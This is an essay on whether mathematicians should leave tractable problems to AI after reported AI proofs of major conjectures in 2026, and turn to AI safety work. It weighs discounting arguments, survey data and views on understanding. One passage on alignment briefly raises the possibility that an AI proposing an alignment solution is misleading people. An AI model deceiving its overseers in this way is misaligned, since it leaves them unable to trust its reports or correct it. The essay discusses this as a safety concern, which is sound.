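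People had spent careers on some of these problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked since about 2009 on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about systems of equations that each link two unknowns. It holds that finding values that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations can be as hard as any problem in NP, even if some choice of values would satisfy 99 per cent. OpenAI's model proved it. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), writes in *The Mathocalypse* that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked". The model also closed a question about quantum computers that Aaronson had liked since 1998, and answered another that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. The second answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

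In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude finished a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks. This settled the original hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out and had been open for 167 years. A month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) ("Young mathematicians lose heart"). The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. Other people have checked all of it by computer, but nobody understands it yet.

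### A prerequisite falls

The result that bears most directly on Aaronson's old argument is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved on 23 November. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The minus signs make an enormous difference. A computer can find the determinant of an n-by-n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows like a fixed power of n, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ. The conjecture was that no method for the permanent gets by with a fixed power. As Aaronson explains, Anthropic proved that any method needs at least

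n^(c·(log n)^(1/3))

operations, where c is some positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 1/4 in place of 1/3. In both, the exponent keeps growing as n does, very slowly, so no fixed power of n is ever enough.

Complexity theorists already had a plan for this problem. Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory programme was aimed at the closely related question of how large a determinant must be to express an n × n permanent. Until October, the best general lower bound on its size grew like n². One of OpenAI's October papers raised that to n³, and seven weeks later the new proofs, which didn't use Mulmuley's programme, showed that no fixed power is enough.

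In 2008, Aaronson advised looking for prerequisite questions, and VP ≠ VNP was about as good an example as his field had. It had a precise statement, anyone competent could recognise an answer, and there was some hope of finding one. Those features also make a problem easy to hand to an AI. Tractability is still a reason to expect that work on a problem will achieve something, but it is now also a reason to expect that an AI will solve the problem first.

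The order of events also poses a problem for Aaronson's argument. He expected people to work through the prerequisites for many generations before anyone built a human-level AI. Instead, machines well short of superintelligence began solving the prerequisites of other hard problems, while nobody had yet shown how to make a much stronger machine safe.

Many tractable problems remain. If each of OpenAI's groups counts as one problem, its model made progress on about one in eleven. P versus NP also remains open, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP, a warm-up for it, barely changed Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ. He had lowered that confidence from 97 to 95 per cent when the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the VP ≠ VNP result raised it only to 96. He has no idea whether a proof of P ≠ NP will come next week or in a year. But a mathematician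 who plans to spend ten years on one of the problems where OpenAI's model made no progress is betting that no model released in that time will solve it first.

### What an earlier answer is worth

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a discovery is valuable only because people get the answer sooner than they otherwise would have. Getting it slightly sooner can matter a lot if they will use it at once, or if it supports other important and urgent work. Otherwise the discovery adds little, because someone else would have made it anyway. This argument applies to researchers who choose tractable problems. Bostrom makes it after repeating a colleague's gibe about winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The mathematician Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, quotes the passage at length and defends it against his angry colleagues.

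Bostrom therefore suggested "deferred gratification". People could leave some of the eternal questions to more capable successors and concentrate on making sure those successors exist. Deferral means leaving a problem for later, more capable AI to solve. He added in a footnote that he was talking about some of the best minds, at the margin, and didn't want everyone to give up pure mathematics.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose a result is worth an amount v in every year that people have it, and discount future benefits at 3 per cent a year. If somebody else would have found the result T years later, finding it now is worth

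v × (1 − e^(−0.03T)) / 0.03

| When somebody else would find it | Value of finding it now |
|---|---|
| Never | 33v |
| In 30 years | 20v |
| In 10 years | 8.6v |
| In 3 years | 2.9v |
| In 1 year | 1.0v |

So a result worth about 33v if nobody else would ever find it is worth about 2.9v, or 91 per cent less, if AI would find it in three years. The 91 per cent figure somewhat overstates AI's effect, because good mathematicians always had rivals. If another person would have found the result in thirty years, AI has cut its value from 20v to 2.9v, which is still a sevenfold drop.

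The research also takes time. If she needs two years and AI would need three, people get the answer only one year sooner, and her work is worth about 0.9v. If she is a doctoral student and needs five years, her work is worth nothing by this measure.

Her case for continuing is much stronger if she is unsure whether AI will solve her problem. If she gives even odds that AI will find the result in three years and that nobody ever will, the average is 18v. Someone who seriously doubts that AI will solve her problem should therefore carry on much as before. After October 2026, that doubt is hard to maintain for anyone whose problem fits on one line and has a checkable answer, though it is much easier for an archaeologist.

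In the earlier comparison, after the growth of the safety field, an extra year of work was worth 0.0012 on the Singularity and 0.0067 on the tractable problem. If AI will solve the tractable problem in three years, and nobody else would have solved it, the value of an extra year on that problem drops to about 0.0006. A year on the Singularity is then worth about twice as much, provided that deferral doesn't also reduce the value of Singularity work.

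Häggström noticed that this way of counting gives odd results when two groups make the same discovery at once. His friends Svante Linusson and Johan Wästlund announced a proof of Parisi's conjecture on the same day as another group. Suppose that without either group the proof would have taken another ten years. Neither group made it arrive any sooner, because the other was announcing it anyway. Each group's work therefore has zero value under Bostrom's rule, even though together they brought the proof forward by a decade. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP each have zero value.

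The puzzle is harmless for one person choosing what to do while everyone else carries on, but it is more serious for a whole profession. If every mathematician stops because they expect AI to do the work, and AI progress then stalls, the work doesn't get done.

A commenter on Häggström's post objected that nobody can tell in advance when the world will need a result. The theorem behind Google's original ranking of web pages was about a century old. Finding it fifty years later would hardly have mattered, but finding it two hundred years later would have mattered very much. This is a fair objection to directing research from above, but a weak one to deferring research by a few years. If a theorem sits unused for a century, v is close to zero until then, and finding it three years early brings almost no benefit.

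Work on present harms fares better in this calculation. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year and AI would have found it three years later, finding it now still saves about 3,000 people who would otherwise have died in the meantime.

### Whether the Singularity can wait too

If people can leave number theory to AI, perhaps they can leave the Singularity to it as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) responds to a version of this idea, which holds that alignment is the only thing to work on now. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make all other preparation irrelevant, while an aligned one can solve people's other problems for them.

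They accept that this is often right. Someone who searches by hand for new drugs shortly before AI transforms drug discovery helps only until then. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to learn about it. But they describe several kinds of work that can't wait.

Some dangers arrive before the help does. A small group could use AI of middling ability to seize control of a country or a company. It would then own the superintelligence that was supposed to put things right. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now. They may agree new rules for outer space around 2027, and the last major space treaty has stood nearly unchanged for almost sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate and people take years to train, and much of that doesn't speed up when the machines do. (In a history that ran ten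 times faster, President Kennedy would have had about twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba.)

Their best example is a bargain that people can make only while they don't know who will win. Before the race is over, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. Afterwards the winner has no reason to share, so even a superintelligence couldn't negotiate the deal then.

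MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who work on machine learning can now influence AI companies by choosing where to work, and could together refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. These workers will lose most of that influence when AI can do their jobs. So a computer scientist who plans to finish her current project before turning to the Singularity may have less influence by then, even if she has learned more.

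MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly take for granted that people should work on alignment now. Unlike a theorem, an alignment solution has a deadline. Suppose it is worth V if people have it before they need it and nothing afterwards, and let q be the chance that AI would supply it in time and people would recognise it as right. A person who finds it now adds an expected (1 − q) × V, which is 0.4V if q is 60 per cent. An alignment researcher would have to put q at 91 per cent before her solution lost as much of its value as the mathematician's theorem did.

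To trust an AI's solution to alignment, people need some reason to think that the AI isn't misleading them, and finding one is a large part of the alignment problem. They can partly avoid this difficulty by using models too weak to be dangerous, or by asking only for work they can check. Proofs are ideal for this because software such as Lean can check them, which is why AI has got so far in mathematics. But a claim that a new AI system shares people's aims doesn't come with a proof of that kind.

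Some safety research seems able to wait. If models can prove theorems in hours, logical problems like those that occupied MIRI for years may be solved quickly once someone states them properly. Newcomers who hope to contribute lemmas may find, like other mathematicians, that models can do that work. But a proof can rest on the wrong definition of safety, as cryptographers have found with definitions of security, and checking the proof won't reveal the mistake.

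### Understanding as the product

Many mathematicians reject Bostrom's accounting because they don't think the answer was ever their main product. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, begins with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis, who left academia to found a machine-learning company, uses his own work as evidence. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions went into a 700-page book by other people, but he got his reputation from a different paper, where he used one of the definitions to settle a famous conjecture. He complains that mathematicians award prizes and jobs for theorems but give no credit for definitions.

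If he is right, AI has mostly taken over the part of the work that the profession rewarded too highly. But he doesn't show that AI will stay bad at definitions. In her first notes on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Moshkovitz reported "a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction. That sounds like a new concept, even if a person wouldn't have chosen it.

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT accept that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions. They still expect society to want mathematicians, partly because mathematics belongs to human culture and teaches people to think, and partly for practical reasons, such as endowments that universities can spend only on mathematics. They want the profession to drop what they call its ownership culture, in which people claim theorems as their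 own, and to judge candidates more by talking to them at length. They also name AI safety as a promising field for mathematicians who need work.

People can't leave understanding to a machine, because it can find a proof for someone but can't understand it for her. Aougab (2026) argues in *Navigating the AI crisis* that if the point of mathematics were just to accumulate truths, society ought to divide its money among people, computer models and planks of wood according to how many truths each produces. He thinks instead that mathematics is by definition something people do, so it dies if they no longer have the time and opportunity to study it.

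In 2014, Häggström considered a related defence, that the value lies in the process and that ordinary humans have to carry it out, but he found it arbitrary. The defence might work for chess, since he gets little thrill from games between computers, but hardly anyone except professional mathematicians can enjoy Wiles's proof, so taxpayers would be paying mathematicians to have a good time. I think his objection is the strongest reply to the whole argument from understanding, and it has become more pressing. In 2026, OpenAI's release included several problems in percolation theory that he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, said the news was too big to comment on yet.

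Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives taxpayers another reason to fund mathematicians. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), he argues that when machines do most intellectual work, a society needs plenty of people who can follow what the machines are doing, or it will end up deferring to them blindly. He calls these people "a form of defense in depth". Funding them doesn't cost much, since the United States has only about 8,000 academic research mathematicians.

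Braverman also thinks that mathematicians should be happy to place less value on results that AI makes easy to get. Most true theorems have no use, so they matter only as much as people decide they do. If somebody found a cheap way to make gold, appraisers could honestly mark it down the same day. An AI can propose questions, but it can't decide what matters to us.

He is right that nobody else can do people's valuing for them, but we can't infer from this how many people should do it for a living. A society could keep its 8,000 mathematicians as a defence and still do better to move the next hundred into AI safety, which is all that Bostrom suggested.

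### Experiments, and papers nobody reads

Deferral looks less attractive in subjects where thinking isn't what slows progress. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected on Planet Musings (2026), expects AI to do most of the work in high-energy theory, and perhaps to have most of the ideas. But he points out that physics is an experimental science, so AI could invent seven new theories of quantum gravity without being able to tell which one describes our universe.

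Most of the time behind one of this year's Nobel Prizes went into building equipment, and a cleverer author would have saved very little of it. In 1988 Francis Halzen had the idea of catching neutrinos by lowering light detectors into the ice at the South Pole. The paper was very short and contained no mathematics, but a large collaboration needed many years to build the detectors.

MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development. So as long as robots can't run the laboratory, an experimenter keeps more of the value in the table than a theorist. She may even gain value if AI gives her better theories to test.

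Strassler is less happy about the October papers. Most are long and extremely hard to read, and he fears that tens of thousands more every month could bring mathematical science to a halt. In August, *The End of Mathematics*, by the algebraic geometer Litt (2026), described how something like this might happen. In its story, AI becomes superhuman at mathematics, but progress stalls anyway. Litt says the story is not a prediction.

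In Daniel Litt's story, universities keep rewarding people for papers after papers have come to take almost no effort to produce. The best career move is then to feed conjectures to a model until it settles one. Nobody else reads the results, and sometimes the author doesn't either. Different groups waste effort on the same problems, as three groups did when they found very similar proofs of a conjecture by Uriel Feige at almost the same time. Mathematicians also stop talking about unfinished work, since a model can often build a whole paper from a few key ideas. Several colleagues have already told Litt that they won't discuss theirs. By the end, models do everything mathematicians do today, and it isn't clear who is learning from them.

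Strassler and Litt have found a real bottleneck, but it may not last. Moshkovitz first described the Unique Games paper as so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She then used that help, and by the end of October, after weeks of work with the conjecture's author and other experts, she was giving two-hour talks explaining the proof to her colleagues. Her case suggests that explaining AI's results is valuable work for an expert right now, but that AI will soon do a lot of the explaining.

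### What students are told

Three mathematics graduate students at MIT who wanted to write to their professors about AI first sent out a questionnaire. It spread to nearly sixty universities and drew 268 replies, mostly from graduate students and some from postdocs, according to DeepTech. The three students published the results at the end of October. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main figures.

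| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with mid-July | about 70% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Prospect of a permanent post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

More than six in ten pay for AI themselves, and about 17 per cent spend $200 a month on it, mainly because they're afraid of falling behind, according to DeepTech.

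A questionnaire that spreads from friend to friend probably reaches worried people first, and people who say they are more likely to leave often stay. The question also asked only whether the odds had changed, so someone whose odds of staying fell from 95 per cent to 90 counts as much as someone who is about to leave. In August, however, a reporter spoke to more than twenty mathematicians for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and found many of them optimistic about what AI would do for their own work in the near future. Still, 70 to 9 is very lopsided, and the students answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.

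Advice to mathematics students has aged quickly. In February, in Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), Fortnow told a worried student to embrace mathematical research but be ready to pivot. He quoted the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible case of a language model having a genuinely new idea. Fortnow didn't disagree, but warned that this could change quickly. It did, and his advice has held up better than Hairer's reassurance. By September, the mathematician Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, was telling about 150 people at Berkeley that their profession might not exist when they graduated. "You need to brace," he said, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). The audience was angry, and one student wasn't sure what to take away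 from the talk.

Most of the more practical advice tells students to use AI without letting it do their learning. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, sums up his philosophy as making the most of AI "in order to know more mathematics". *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026* (siddevic, 2026) is by a theorist who had just finished a PhD and decided against a postdoc, partly because of AI. He recommends that students learn the proof-checking language Lean, get good at choosing problems and explaining ideas, and take responsibility for a whole subfield instead of a string of papers. A student could have AI formalise every theorem in the area, repair the gaps, and then look for the connections that matter. He also mentions an eighteen-year-old who sent him a proof of a problem that he and his co-authors had posed in 2024. It turned out that GPT-5.6 could solve the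 problem in one attempt.

Working on tractable problems also trains people to solve harder ones. A commenter under Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* complained about an OpenAI result on the permanent from the summer. He wrote that it used a known method and taught experts little, but that it would have been an excellent project for a student, and an AI company had taken it. Bostrom's calculation leaves out the value of this training. The training matters for safety research too, because people who will have to judge an AI's proposed solutions in ten years need to learn how on something easier. Teachers have always set exercises with known answers, and they can do the same with problems AI has solved, but students may not work for years on a question when they could look up the answer.

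Aaronson spent part of the summer at a camp, teaching theoretical computer science to eleven- and twelve-year-olds with pencils and whiteboards. Even the children knew that AI could do the puzzles better. He asked himself whether he would want a solution to P versus NP if it meant people would stop passing mathematics on to curious children.

A student choosing a thesis this year could similarly ask whether she would still be glad to have worked on it if AI proved the main theorem in her second year. Few of the survey respondents seem likely to say yes. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 of them would be "very unhappy" and six would be "very happy".
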